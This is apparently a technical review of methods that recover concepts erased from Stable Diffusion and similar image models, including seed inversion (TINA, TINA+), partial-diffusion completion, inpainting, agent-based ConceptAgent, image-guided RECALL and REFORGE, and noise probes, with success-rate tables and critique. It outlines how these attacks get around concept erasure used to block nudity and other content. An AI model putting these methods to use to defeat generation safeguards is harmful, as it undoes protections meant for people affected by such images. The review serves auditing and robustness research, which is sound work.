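$$d_{\mathcal N}(E,R)=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)} .$$

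The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. A ratio near 1 means that the erased concept's seeds are about as ordinary as the others. Successful erasure should give a high ratio. Rusanovsky and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that scores 43. The highest score for any real method was 2.49, for ESD on parachutes.

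The regenerated pictures were also accurate. The 2024 preprint of *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* gives figures for each model, a few of which changed slightly in the final version. The table compares ESD with the unerased model. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures pixel accuracy in decibels, and 28.7 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 4% of the full brightness range.

| Concept | Detection rate, ESD / original | PSNR in dB, ESD / original | Relative distance, ESD / original |
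|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 96% / 96% | 28.8 / 28.7 | 2.00 / 2.06 |
| Parachute | 98% / 96% | 32.5 / 32.5 | 2.43 / 2.17 |
| Garbage truck | 84% / 82% | 28.9 / 29.0 | 1.86 / 1.98 |
| Tench | 78% / 78% | 31.4 / 31.4 | 0.42 / 0.52 |
| Van Gogh's style | 88% / 88% | 27.3 / 27.6 | 1.77 / 1.76 |

The erased model is almost indistinguishable from the original on all three measures. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that erased models don't forget. But the results could also match because the test mostly measures how well inversion can store a picture in a seed, whatever the model knows about the subject. The comparisons use the original model as a control for perfect memory, but they lack the opposite control, a model that never knew the concept.

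In one model with nudity erased, the inverted seeds of the erased set were about as likely as those of the reference set, but both sets had average NLLs above 24,000, at least 12 standard deviations from the average for random seeds. Random sampling would practically never produce a seed of such length. And since NLL depends only on length, a seed with a normal score could still have visible structure in its entries. The pictures of erased concepts were also generated with Stable Diffusion, following the UnlearnDiffAtk protocol, while the reference pictures were everyday photographs from COCO.

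In one check, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into 8-by-8 patches, shuffled them, inverted the scrambled picture on a model that had lost churches, regenerated it, and put the patches back in order. The result still looked a good deal like a church. Its CLIP similarity to the word was 0.29, against 0.32 for the original picture, although a classifier's confidence fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. No model learns to draw scrambled churches, so the seed must have carried much of the arrangement. However, the reconstruction was poor, at 15 dB, and the seed's NLL rose from 23,050 to 23,890. The team takes this as a sign that their measures respond when a picture is implausible. It also suggests that inversion can store something of a strange picture, but stores familiar ones better.

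### Many seeds for one picture

A defender might try to block the seed that leads to each forbidden picture, so Rusanovsky and colleagues looked for several widely separated seeds for the same picture. They started with an unrelated "support" photograph and found a latent that the decoder turns into it. They then adjusted this latent over 3,000 optimisation steps until it decoded to the target church, and inverted the result to a seed. Different support photographs led to different seeds, and the team obtained at least ten for each of five target pictures per concept.

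The seeds recovered for a single picture were far apart. Under ESD, their cosine distance (1 minus their cosine similarity) averaged 0.62 for churches and 0.80 for parachutes, compared with very close to 1 for two independent random seeds. Reconstructions were less accurate than with one seed per picture. Under ESD, PSNR for churches fell from 28.8 to 23.1 dB, and the detection rate for tench fell from 78% to 46%. The distances from each picture's original seed varied by only about 2%, so the alternatives lie roughly on a sphere around it. Rusanovsky and colleagues suggest that one could generate any number of these seeds, and that erasing a concept fully may be intractable.

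Many different seeds can regenerate nearly the same picture, which is a practical problem for any defence that relies on a list of forbidden seeds. This variety is weaker evidence about whether an erased model retains the concept, because it arises before the diffusion model is involved. Many different latents decode to nearly the same picture, and each has its own seed. None of the erasure methods changes the decoder, and the original model's seeds were just as far apart as the erased models'.

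### What the prompt does to a recovered seed

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) used DDIM inversion without refinement. They generated 150 pictures for each of ten everyday categories, such as cats, ships and trucks, with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then inverted the pictures and regenerated them with models erased by ESD, UCE and Receler, an adversarially trained method. The concept reproduction rate is the share of regenerated pictures in which GroundingDINO, an object detector, found the concept.

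In the white-box tests, the team used the erased model for both inversion and generation. In the black-box tests, they inverted the pictures on an original model and gave the erased model only the resulting seed. The table shows averages over the ten categories.

| Test | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, random seed | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| White-box, null text | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
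| White-box, prompt names the concept | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
| Black-box, null text | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Black-box, prompt names the concept | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |
| Black-box, null text, seed from Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 89.9% | 78.1% | 90.5% |

With null text, the white-box attacks regenerate the concept nearly as often as ordinary prompts produce it in the original model (96.1%). Learned embeddings succeeded 56% of the time against Receler, which uses adversarial training, compared with about 90% against ESD and UCE. But inverted seeds succeeded as often against Receler as against the other two, so adversarial training gave no added protection against them.

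Naming the concept lowers the success rate against ESD and Receler. This is expected for ESD, because the name triggers the steering it learned. UCE instead makes the name behave like a bland substitute, and in the white-box test the name did little to lower the success rate against it. Vague prompts also lowered the white-box rates, to between 71% and 77% for "image" and between 48% and 57% for "object". Guidance may explain part of this, because any non-empty prompt makes its factor of 7.5 take effect again.

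The black-box results reveal more about the erased models than the white-box results do. A seed found on the original model will reproduce its picture only if the erased model follows nearly the same trajectory without a prompt. UCE does, with a success rate of 95.2% in the black-box test and 94.9% in the white-box test, which fits a method that edits only the way words enter the network. For ESD, the rate falls from 92.9% in the white-box test to 57.3% in the black-box test, so its edit must have changed unprompted generation as well, at least along trajectories leading to these pictures. Inversion on the erased model compensates by finding a different seed, so white-box success can be high even when erasure has considerably changed what the model does without a prompt.

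The models erased with ESD, Receler and UCE all came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, yet seeds from version 1.5 worked better than seeds from 1.4 against ESD and Receler. Weng and colleagues suggest that a mismatched model produces latents outside the region that erasure suppressed. That explanation fits at most two of the three methods, because switching from 1.4 to 1.5 seeds lowered the success rate against UCE from 95.2% to 78.1%.

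In these tests, "black-box" means that the attacker doesn't need the erased model's weights but does need a closely related model and a way to submit a chosen seed latent. A hosted service that accepts only prompts doesn't let users submit a latent. Image-editing software often works by inversion, so a user who edits an existing picture may reintroduce an erased concept without intending an attack. Weng and colleagues give this as a reason to test inversion, and they also propose a defence that disturbs parts of the latent during generation.

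### Solving each step instead of approximating it

TINA (text-free inversion attack), which Xiang and colleagues presented in 2026, keeps the prompt empty and tries to remove the approximation error. Define

$$f^*(z)=C_1z_{t-1}+C_2\,\epsilon_\theta(z,t,\varnothing).$$

The correct latent is a *fixed point* of this function: put $z_t$ in, and $z_t$ comes out. TINA starts from the ordinary DDIM estimate and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce the squared gap

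$$\mathcal L_t(z)=\|f^*(z)-z\|_2^2 .$$

A one-dimensional toy shows how refinement helps. Keep the numbers from the earlier example, so that $z_{t-1}=1.118$ and the correct answer is 1.1. Suppose that the network's prediction is simply $\epsilon(z)=2z-1.7$ at both noise levels, which gives the required 0.5 at $z=1.1$. The function then becomes

$$f^*(z)\approx0.994+0.213\,(2z-1.7)\approx0.632+0.425z .$$

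Standard inversion evaluates this once, at 1.118, and uses the result, 1.1076. Feeding each result back in gives 1.1032, then 1.1014, then 1.1006, which removes more than half of the remaining error each time.

Repeated substitution converges here because the slope, 0.425, is less than 1. With a slope of 1.5, each round would increase the error. Gradient descent on the squared gap can still work in that case, because it follows the direction that narrows the gap. TINA makes 25 gradient updates at each of its 50 steps, which requires the erased model's weights and 1,250 forward and backward passes through the network per picture. More rounds of repeated substitution don't always improve the result. In one example from the *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* preprint, increasing Renoise's iterations from five to ten reduced the PSNR of a church image from 26.3 to 16.9 dB.

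Xiang and colleagues tested how much refinement matters on a model from which ESD had erased the tench, a fish. Standard inversion with a text prompt recovered the tench in 30% of cases, TINA with too few updates in 46%, and full TINA in 70%. They also tested EasyInv, a recent general-purpose inversion method, with null text against five erasure methods. It recovered the tench in 24% to 34% of cases, compared with 68% to 78% for TINA.

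Xiang and colleagues argue that text-guided inversion fails because the defence works against the prompt. Yet Rusanovsky and colleagues recovered 78% of tench images from an ESD model using captions and Renoise, so inversion with a caption can succeed if it is accurate enough. Plain inversion can also succeed with null text, as it did more than 92% of the time in M-ErasureBench.

Differences in scoring and sampling probably account for much of the latter gap. For M-ErasureBench, the image must show a recognisable dog or ship, and a rough layout may be enough. In the tench test, a classifier must pick this fish from 1,000 categories, and Van Gogh's style depends on fine brushwork that plain inversion blurs. Weng and colleagues used DDIM for both inversion and generation, whereas Xiang and colleagues inverted with DDIM and generated with a different sampler, linear multistep. Another sampler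 would not retrace the DDIM path perfectly, even if the DDIM equation were solved exactly.

TINA did worst on Van Gogh's style after STEREO had erased it, recovering 44%. In the failures, the composition survived but the brushwork and bold colours did not, which suggests that a seed can preserve a picture's layout without restoring its style. Xiang and colleagues suggest that STEREO's training may have disturbed the internal representation of the style, and that a style may be spread more diffusely through the weights than an object is.

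### Success rates against the strongest defences

In August 2026 Xiang and colleagues released TINA+, which adds a constraint on the size of the latents because unconstrained inversion could reconstruct pictures even from a randomly initialised network. It also replaces the first tenth of the inversion steps, where the latents are nearly clean, with random noise added directly to the picture. The table lists the best result from the team's five prompt-based attacks, followed by TINA+'s success rates.

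| Erased concept | ESD: best prompt attack / TINA+ | AdvUnlearn: best prompt attack / TINA+ | STEREO: best prompt attack / TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 66% / 90% | 8% / 92% | 10% / 78% |
| Garbage truck | 32% / 74% | 8% / 80% | 6% / 66% |
| Parachute | 58% / 84% | 16% / 88% | 6% / 80% |
| Tench | 46% / 64% | 8% / 80% | 2% / 66% |
| Van Gogh's style | 32% / 60% | 2% / 68% | 0% / 46% |

The same pattern holds for the other two tasks. For nudity, TINA+ averaged 92% across eight defences, while the best prompt attack averaged 57%. For three real people, both kinds of attack succeeded in at least 90% of cases against ESD. Against STEREO, the prompt attacks always failed and TINA+ averaged 68%.

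UnlearnDiffAtk outperformed TINA+ against Forget-Me-Not, an early erasure method, on all four objects (100% versus 82% for the tench, for example). It also recovered Van Gogh's style more often from two other methods. Where a defence still allows text prompts to recover the concept, searching for words works at least as well as searching for a starting noise.

TINA+'s success rates depend little on the defence. For churches, they range from 78% to 94% across eight defences, while those of the best prompt attack range from 4% to 98%. Xiang and colleagues infer that the defences cut the links between words and pictures but leave the visual knowledge in place. This was already clear for AdvUnlearn, which does not edit the denoising network. TINA+ has its lowest success rates against STEREO for churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and Van Gogh's style, so STEREO may have weakened something besides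 the links to text. But rates across defences would also be nearly uniform if they were limited mainly by the accuracy of the inversion and the strictness of the detector. A success rate for TINA+ on the original model would help show how many of its failures are due to erasure.

Xiang and colleagues also looked inside ESD models. They used t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together, to project 50 recovered seeds for each of the four objects onto a plane. The seeds formed no groups, but activations computed from them in the middle of the network separated clearly into churches, tench, parachutes and garbage trucks. The team regards this as consistent with concept-related representations surviving erasure. The clusters show that the seeds contain information about the object that t-SNE could not find in the raw numbers. However, a network could separate the seeds this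 way without having learned the objects, because pictures of fish and churches also differ in colour and layout.

The attack also works on PixArt, whose denoiser is a transformer rather than the U-Net used in Stable Diffusion. No erased version of PixArt was available, so the team used ESD to remove parachutes. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes in 50 attempts, while TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50 (84%). The team chose parachutes because PixArt can't generate a tench even before erasure. The tench would therefore be a natural test of whether inversion can generate a concept the model never learned.

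### Why learned words and recovered seeds are hard to compare

Concept Inversion, the attack that learns a new word from example pictures, did much worse than TINA+ in the same experiments. It recovered Van Gogh's style in 8% of attempts against ESD and 4% against STEREO, compared with 60% and 46% for TINA+. One reason was that the learned word mostly produced portraits of Van Gogh rather than pictures in his style.

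The two attacks have different tasks, though. For the tench, Concept Inversion learns a single embedding from 30 pictures and must then produce new pictures of the fish from random seeds. TINA+ computes a separate seed for each picture and succeeds if that seed reproduces the picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a word embedding has 768 entries, while a seed latent has 16,384, as many as the latent of the picture itself. A seed that reproduces one particular church may therefore have supplied a good part of the picture, whereas most of the detail must come from the model when a single learned embedding produces many different churches.

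This also limits what an attacker gains. To use TINA+, an attacker needs a picture of the concept, the erased model's weights, and control over the starting noise, and gets back a copy of the same picture. The test was also favourable to the method, because the pictures in these experiments came from the original Stable Diffusion, so the erased model had to reproduce images that its unedited version had generated. The method is more obviously useful to an auditor, who can easily obtain pictures of churches and wants to know what the model can still reconstruct.

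Other searches over starting noise need no target picture. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026), which covers models that generate images in very few steps, uses a reward to guide the search towards noise that regenerates the erased concept. The reward still brings in outside information about the concept, such as what counts as a church.

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) examines erased concepts that return under ordinary random noise, without searching for a special starting noise. A prompt that looks safe with one seed may produce the concept with another. The first row of the M-ErasureBench table gives an example, using images generated from plain prompts and 30 random seeds. With ESD, the detector still found the erased concept in 10% of images for birds and 59% for automobiles. These tests used no input image or optimisation, so the automobiles came from the model itself unless the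 detector was wrong.

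## What happens when generation starts from a partly formed image?

Someone who controls the sampler can also skip the early steps and give the erased model a latent in which a picture has begun to form. This doesn't require searching for a special seed. The latent can come from the original model, or from a photograph or rough drawing with noise added. Because the latent already contains part of the picture, a church in the finished image may come partly from the latent's source and partly from the erased model.

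### How much of a picture an early latent holds

Under Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is about 0.12 after 5 of 50 steps and about 0.19 after 10. If we treat the latent at that point as a mixture of a clean picture and noise, then after 10 steps

$$z_t\approx0.19\,z_0+0.98\,\epsilon .$$

The noise is much larger than the picture in any single entry, but it mostly averages out over a large area. After 10 steps, in a block of 16 by 16 entries where the clean latent equals 1 throughout, perhaps a patch of pale sky, the picture contributes 0.19 to the block's average. The noise in that average has a standard deviation of $0.98/16\approx0.06$, so the picture's contribution is about three times the noise. After 5 steps the ratio is about two. For a church window one entry wide, it is only 0.2 even after 10 steps. Broad shapes and colours therefore emerge first,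 while the details are still undetermined.

The word "church" affects the image in large part by selecting those broad shapes. Once a tall dark form stands against a pale sky, even the null-text prediction tends to sharpen it, so an edit that only weakened the word's effect can prevent less. Sun and colleagues built ConceptAgent on this reasoning and cite their model-switching experiment in its support. But in ordinary use the model receives the prompt at every step, and guidance keeps multiplying the prompt's influence. An erased model that steers away from churches when it receives the word can therefore keep doing so after the layout has appeared.

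### Letting the erased model finish

Lu and colleagues measured how much starting from a partly formed image helps an erased model generate the erased concept. In their *partial diffusion completion* probe, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 ran for 5 or 10 of 50 steps, and an erased model then completed the image with the original prompt. They tested ten erased objects and three erased artistic styles. For objects, an image counted as a success if an image classifier's top prediction was the erased object. When the original model finished its own images, the success rate was 78.0%.

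The table also gives the rates for plain prompts and for unerased objects. RECE is a closed-form method, like UCE. It repeatedly finds and removes embeddings that still regenerate the concept.

| Erasure method | Plain prompt | After 5 original steps | After 10 original steps | Other concepts, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
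| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

Running the original model for the first tenth of the trajectory raises UCE's rate from 4.4% to 42.7%. Five more steps from the original model add 19 points for UCE but only 4 for ESD-u. This difference fits what each method edits. UCE changes only how words enter the network, so most of the network can still draw a church once the layout exists. ESD-u changes the rest of the network and can disturb a church that has already begun to appear. The seed experiments by Weng and colleagues are consistent with this, as seeds found on the original model worked far better on UCE than on ESD.

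Two of the methods would have looked more effective under prompt attacks alone. In the same study, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered the objects from RECE in 7.2% of cases and from STEREO in 3.7%, well below the completion rates after 10 steps.

Gradient ascent and task vectors were the most robust erasure methods, and the general damage they cause explains only part of this. The gradient-ascent models still generated other objects about half the time, but they completed the erased object in only 3.2% of cases. STEREO damaged other concepts about as much, yet its models completed the erased object in 21.2% of cases.

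A high completion rate doesn't mean that the erased model could have produced the object alone. After 10 steps the original model has supplied the outline and main colours, and a network that can generate walls, roofs and windows might turn a steeple-shaped blur into something that a classifier labels as a church. The rates also rise between 5 and 10 steps partly because the original model has completed more of the denoising. Completion does show that UCE and ESD-x leave intact most of the model's ability to turn such a blur into a church. It is more a diagnostic than an attack, because anyone who can run the original model for 10 steps can let it finish the image.

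### Filling a hole in a picture

*Inpainting* gives the model the visible part of an image instead of a noisy latent. Lu and colleagues masked the center of pictures of each concept and used models that had undergone concept erasure to fill it in. They reasoned that if erasure had really removed the concept of a church from a model, the model should fail to restore the middle of a church.

The classifier's results on the completed pictures differ little between methods. It recognised the object in 77.7% of pictures completed by the original model and in 61.7% to 69.1% of those completed by the erased ones. Gradient ascent scored 61.7% and STEREO 63.8%, although Lu and colleagues describe the fills from these two methods as showing little or nothing meaningful. The classifier was applied to the whole picture, and most of a church was still visible around the hole. Running it on the same pictures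 with the hole left blank would show how much of the 62% to 69% is due to the models' fills.

Lu and colleagues also measured the CLIP similarity between the filled area alone and the concept's name. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. Although the score excludes the visible surroundings, the model still receives them as input, so it can continue a roofline, a row of arches or a patch of thick brushwork across a gap even if it can't generate one from scratch. The order is also odd, because gradient ascent scored higher than ESD-u here although it resisted every other probe better. The recognisable image that a task-vector model filled in was *Starry Night*, where the visible part of the painting supplied the palette and the direction of the strokes.

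### Starting from a permitted look-alike

ConceptAgent, which Sun and colleagues released in May 2026, gets its starting layout by prompting the erased model for something that model still draws. It therefore needs neither the original model nor a picture of the erased concept. To recover a golf ball, for instance, it might prompt for an orange, keep the outline and colour it white.

The attack uses four components, each run by a general-purpose multimodal language model. The Strategist breaks the erased concept into shape, colours, surface texture and typical surroundings, and proposes permitted objects of similar shape. The Guesser has the erased model draw those objects, cuts out their silhouettes with a segmentation model and applies the target's colours. It then encodes the coloured silhouette as a latent and adds noise using the usual training formula. The erased model denoises this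 latent, guided by a prompt that describes textures and materials. The Director pastes the resulting object into a background and blends it in by adding a little noise and denoising again. The Referee ranks the candidates by realism and resemblance to the target.

Sun and colleagues tested UCE, RECE and SPEED, another method that edits weights directly while trying to protect unrelated concepts. They generated 200 images per concept and again used an image classifier as the detector. The table shows the results with GPT-5 running the agents. Each pair gives the figure for the erased model without the attack, then with it.

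| Model | Golf ball | Tench | Garbage truck | Pistol | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no attack | 95.0% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| UCE | 0.5% / 79.5% | 0.0% / 79.0% | 0.5% / 78.0% | 20.0% / 98.0% | 5.3% / 83.6% |
| RECE | 0.0% / 77.0% | 0.0% / 72.0% | 0.0% / 67.0% | 0.0% / 83.0% | 0.0% / 74.8% |
| SPEED | 31.0% / 75.5% | 45.0% / 67.5% | 4.5% / 73.0% | 7.0% / 91.5% | 21.9% / 76.9% |

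The averages stayed between 76.0% and 83.6% when Gemini 3.0 or the much smaller Qwen 7B replaced GPT-5, so the attack doesn't depend on an especially strong language model.

For pistols under UCE, the attack succeeded more often than direct prompts to the unedited model (98.0% against 94.0%). Selection may be the reason, because the Strategist proposes 100 layouts and the Director makes three versions of each, which gives the Referee up to 300 candidates to choose from. If the reported images were chosen this way, their success rate isn't comparable with that of a single image from a plain prompt.

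The language model also supplies a good deal of information about the tench from outside the erased model, because it chooses the shape and colours, writes the description and judges the results. These experiments don't separate the effect of the starting layout from that of the descriptive words, which might recover some objects even from random noise. The defences tested, UCE and RECE, also favoured the attack because they edit cross-attention and leave the rest of the denoising network unchanged. The completion results suggest that STEREO or gradient ascent would have been a harder test.

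Sun and colleagues call the setting black-box because the attack uses no weights or gradients. But the attack must start generation from a noised image, so it requires a program with an image-to-image mode.

### Do different trajectories meet?

Sun and colleagues argue that the attack works because the latents of a permitted object and an erased one become indistinguishable at some sampling step, after which both trajectories lead to the erased concept. Their theorem assumes that each step is Lipschitz, so nearby latents stay fairly close, but not injective, so two different latents can produce the same next one.

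For an idealised sampler with infinitely small steps and no added noise, this can't happen between two latents that share a model and a prompt. Such a sampler follows a differential equation, $dx/dt=f(x,t)$. If $f$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two latents, then their paths $x_a$ and $x_b$ satisfy

$$\|x_a(s)-x_b(s)\|\ \ge\ e^{-L|s-t|}\,\|x_a(t)-x_b(t)\| .$$

The right-hand side can become small but never reaches zero. With $L|s-t|=3$, for example, the gap can shrink to 5% of its original size. Two different paths can therefore come very close but never meet.

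Real samplers take finite steps, which weakens this guarantee. From the DDIM inversion formula, two latents $z$ and $z'$ land on the same next latent only if

$$z-z'=C_2\big[\epsilon_\theta(z,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z',t,c)\big].$$

For two latents to merge, the noise prediction must therefore change at least $1/C_2$ times as fast as the latent. In the earlier toy example, $C_2$ was 0.213, which gives a threshold of about 4.7. The prediction changed only twice as fast as the latent, so no two latents could merge. More steps make $C_2$ smaller and raise the threshold, while strong guidance can make the prediction change faster.

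The theorem assumes that such mergers occur but does not prove it. Even if some pair of latents merges, the assumption does not guarantee that one represents an orange and the other a golf ball. A merger also does not determine what the final image shows. With the same model, prompt and random numbers, both latents then produce the same image, which could just as well be an orange as a golf ball.

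The uniqueness argument doesn't rule out the attack either, because it applies only to paths with the same prompt. The network produces different velocities for "an orange" and a description of a golf ball, so a path under one prompt can cross a path under the other. Adding noise during sampling, as ConceptAgent's sampler does at every step, weakens the argument further. Lu and colleagues describe sampling without noise as an ordinary differential equation and sampling with noise as a stochastic one, in which a latent can move near paths that the deterministic sampler would never approach.

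The attack doesn't really need trajectories to meet. It places a latent partway along by adding noise to a drawing, and all it needs is for the network to treat the result as a plausible noisy golf ball. How well noise hides the difference between two clean latents $x_a$ and $x_b$ depends on the ratio

$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\|x_a-x_b\| .$$

When the ratio is about 1 or below, the noisy versions are hard to tell apart. If the latents differ by 0.05 in each of their 16,384 entries, they are 6.4 apart, and the ratio is about 1.3 at the noise level reached after 10 of 50 steps. If they differ by 1 in each entry, the ratio is about 25. Noise therefore hides small differences but not large ones, which would explain why the starting object has to resemble the target. Sun and colleagues support their account with success rates and example images, but they don't report measured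 distances between latents.

### Optimised pictures alongside the prompt

Two further attacks use the same image-to-image route, but begin with a picture of the erased concept. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, presented RECALL, a white-box attack that adjusts an input picture and leaves the text prompt as it was. For churches, the attacker takes one reference picture of a church and begins with an image that is mostly random noise plus a little of the reference. With $z_{\mathrm{ref},t}$ and $z_{\mathrm{adv},t}$ for noised latents of the reference and the adjustable image, the attack tries to bring the erased model's predictions for the two together:

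$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}=\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_{\mathrm{ref},t},t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_{\mathrm{adv},t},t,c)\big\|_2^2 .$$

It also periodically mixes some of the reference back in. The attacker then decodes the adjusted latent into an ordinary image and submits it with the prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested ten erasure methods with 50 prompts for each of three harmless concepts. They also tried the prompt alone, the unaltered reference picture alone, and the two together. The table gives success rates averaged across the ten methods.

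| Concept | Prompt only | Reference only | Prompt and reference | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 26.4% | 15.2% | 34.6% | 62.4% | 73.4% |
| Parachute | 19.0% | 83.2% | 69.2% | 59.8% | 97.0% |
| Van Gogh's style | 59.6% | 0.0% | 37.2% | 97.2% | 97.4% |

On three sets of prompts for nudity, RECALL averaged 65% to 88% and UnlearnDiffAtk 44% to 77%.

The parachute result looks the most impressive but is probably the least informative about the erased models. With no text or optimisation, the reference picture produced a parachute 83.2% of the time, presumably because much of the parachute in it survived the added noise. Adding the prompt lowered this to 69.2%, as expected if the word triggers the erasure. For Van Gogh, an image counted as a success if his style was among the detector's top ten predictions. Plain prompts met this criterion 59.6% of the time, and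 RECALL did no better than UnlearnDiffAtk.

Churches make a better test because neither the prompt nor the reference picture works well alone. RECALL's success rate there ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the erasure method. It is less clear that the optimisation explains the gain. Using the reference picture directly would reduce the loss to zero, yet submitting it with the prompt succeeded only 34.6% of the time, so something other than a low loss must help. The remaining noise may let the model follow the prompt more closely, and Liu and colleagues report that starting from noise makes the images more varied and closer to the text. RECALL also stops as soon as the concept appears, so it may make many attempts where the simple baselines make one.

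Liu and colleagues argue that the attack draws on the model's own concept rather than copying the reference. They replaced the church picture with three others from the internet, and success stayed at 92% to 96% against ESD and 66% to 72% against UCE. The generated images also varied more than those made from the reference alone. This is good evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from the picture. Different prompts and fresh noise would vary the setting and details even if the reference always supplied the basic shape of a church.

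RECALL requires the erased model's weights. *REFORGE* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by preparing the image on a public model that stands in for the target. The attack first simplifies a reference image into a few broad strokes of flat colour. It then moves the simplified image's latent towards the reference's by reducing the squared distance between them, concentrating its changes in the regions that the stand-in's cross-attention links to the concept's name. Finally, it gives the target model the resulting image and the ordinary prompt, with at most ten attempts at generation.

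The table compares the prompt alone with REFORGE. DoCo trains the erased model against an adversary, MACE combines closed-form edits with small added modules, and ConceptPrune removes selected neurons.

| Erasure method | Parachute: prompt / REFORGE | Van Gogh's style: prompt / REFORGE |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 15.6% / 93.3% | 58.3% / 64.6% |
| UCE | 6.7% / 71.1% | 100% / 97.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.4% / 57.8% | 14.6% / 20.8% |
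| DoCo | 46.7% / 91.1% | 70.8% / 83.3% |
| MACE | 6.7% / 11.1% | 83.3% / 83.3% |
| ConceptPrune | 95.6% / 97.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Average | 29.3% / 70.4% | 71.2% / 75.0% |

The average rose from 48% to 67% for nudity but by less than four points for Van Gogh's style, which several of these models had barely lost to begin with. Broad strokes also seem poorly suited to conveying a style that depends on fine brushwork.

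REFORGE's gain is large for parachutes, but Zou and colleagues compared it only with the plain prompt and with attacks on the text. Because RECALL reached 83% with an unaltered picture, REFORGE also needs to be compared with its reference image, or the simplified painting, before any optimisation.

Attacks succeeded 57.8% of the time against AdvUnlearn, so training against altered prompts gives limited protection when an image accompanies the prompt, even if the attacker can't see the weights. MACE appears to resist, with a success rate of only 11.1% against it. But in the RECALL experiments, attacks restored the erased concept "parachute" at least 88% of the time against all ten methods tested, including MACE, so its resistance probably doesn't extend to an attacker who has the weights.

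## Can the denoising direction be corrected at each step?

An attacker can also leave the seed latent random and the prompt unchanged, and alter the steps the sampler takes from one latent to the next. If erasure turns each step slightly away from churches, small corrections might bring them back. The simplest method adds random noise, so that some runs produce churches by chance. Others choose the correction with a classifier or a small trained controller. None of these methods gives the model a picture of the concept, although those that choose their corrections need something that can recognise it.

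### Adding noise after each step

The noise probe by Lu and colleagues runs an erased model with the original prompt and adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step. Ordinary DDIM puts back the noise that the network has just predicted. The probe replaces part of it with new random numbers $\epsilon$:

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{\big|1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\lambda\sigma_t^2\big|}\;\hat\epsilon+\lambda\,\sigma_t\,\epsilon .$$

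Here $\lambda$ multiplies $\sigma_t$, the usual amount of fresh noise in stochastic sampling. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives DDIM, and $\lambda=1$ gives an ordinary stochastic sampler. In the earlier DDIM example, where $\bar\alpha$ rose from 0.64 to 0.81, $\sigma_t$ is about 0.33, and DDIM adds back the predicted noise with a weight of 0.44. At $\lambda=1$ that weight falls to 0.28 and fresh noise makes up the difference. At $\lambda=1.5$ it falls to 0.15, the fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.50, and the latent contains about 20% more noise than the network was trained on at that stage.

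Lu and colleagues tried six values of $\lambda$ from 1.0 to 1.85, each with four slight rescalings of the added noise, which gave 24 images per prompt. Higher values of $\lambda$ left the images visibly noisy. For each prompt, they used CLIP to select the image closest to the concept's name. The table gives the share of selected images that an image classifier recognised as the erased object, with plain prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk for comparison.

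| Erasure method | Plain prompt | Noise probe | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 30.7% | 21.0% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 27.7% | 16.6% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 21.9% | 26.8% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 13.0% | 7.2% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.7% |

Random noise did better than an optimised token search against both versions of ESD and against RECE, but part of the gain must come from keeping the best of 24 images.

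Much of the effect also appears with ordinary stochastic sampling. At $\lambda=1$, the classifier recognised the concept in 20.6% of images from ESD-x, 18.3% from UCE and 13.8% from ESD-u. The stronger noise adds less than four percentage points for UCE but doubles the rate for ESD-u. It isn't clear whether CLIP also picked the best of several images in this comparison. If it didn't, a user could recover some erased objects just by choosing a common stochastic sampler, and tests that use only deterministic sampling make erasure look more effective than it is.

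The CLIP scores in the same comparison are less reliable. Those listed for the noise probe are probably a copying error, because they match the Concept Inversion scores in the workshop paper by Lu and colleagues to two decimal places.

### Why wandering can undo a deflection

Suppose a single number describes the latent, with a church at +1 and a plain house at −1. The network moves positive values towards the church and negative values towards the house. Erasure adds −0.1 at each of the first three steps, so a latent that would have reached 0.2 reaches −0.1 instead, and a deterministic sampler then takes it to the house. If the next step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the latent has about a 37% chance of landing above zero, where the network moves it towards the church.

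Noise can just as easily move a latent from the church side to the house side. It helps on balance when erasure has sent most runs to the house side and the push from erasure has since weakened. Even then, it helps only if the network still pulls positive values towards a church, and erasure may have destroyed that pull.

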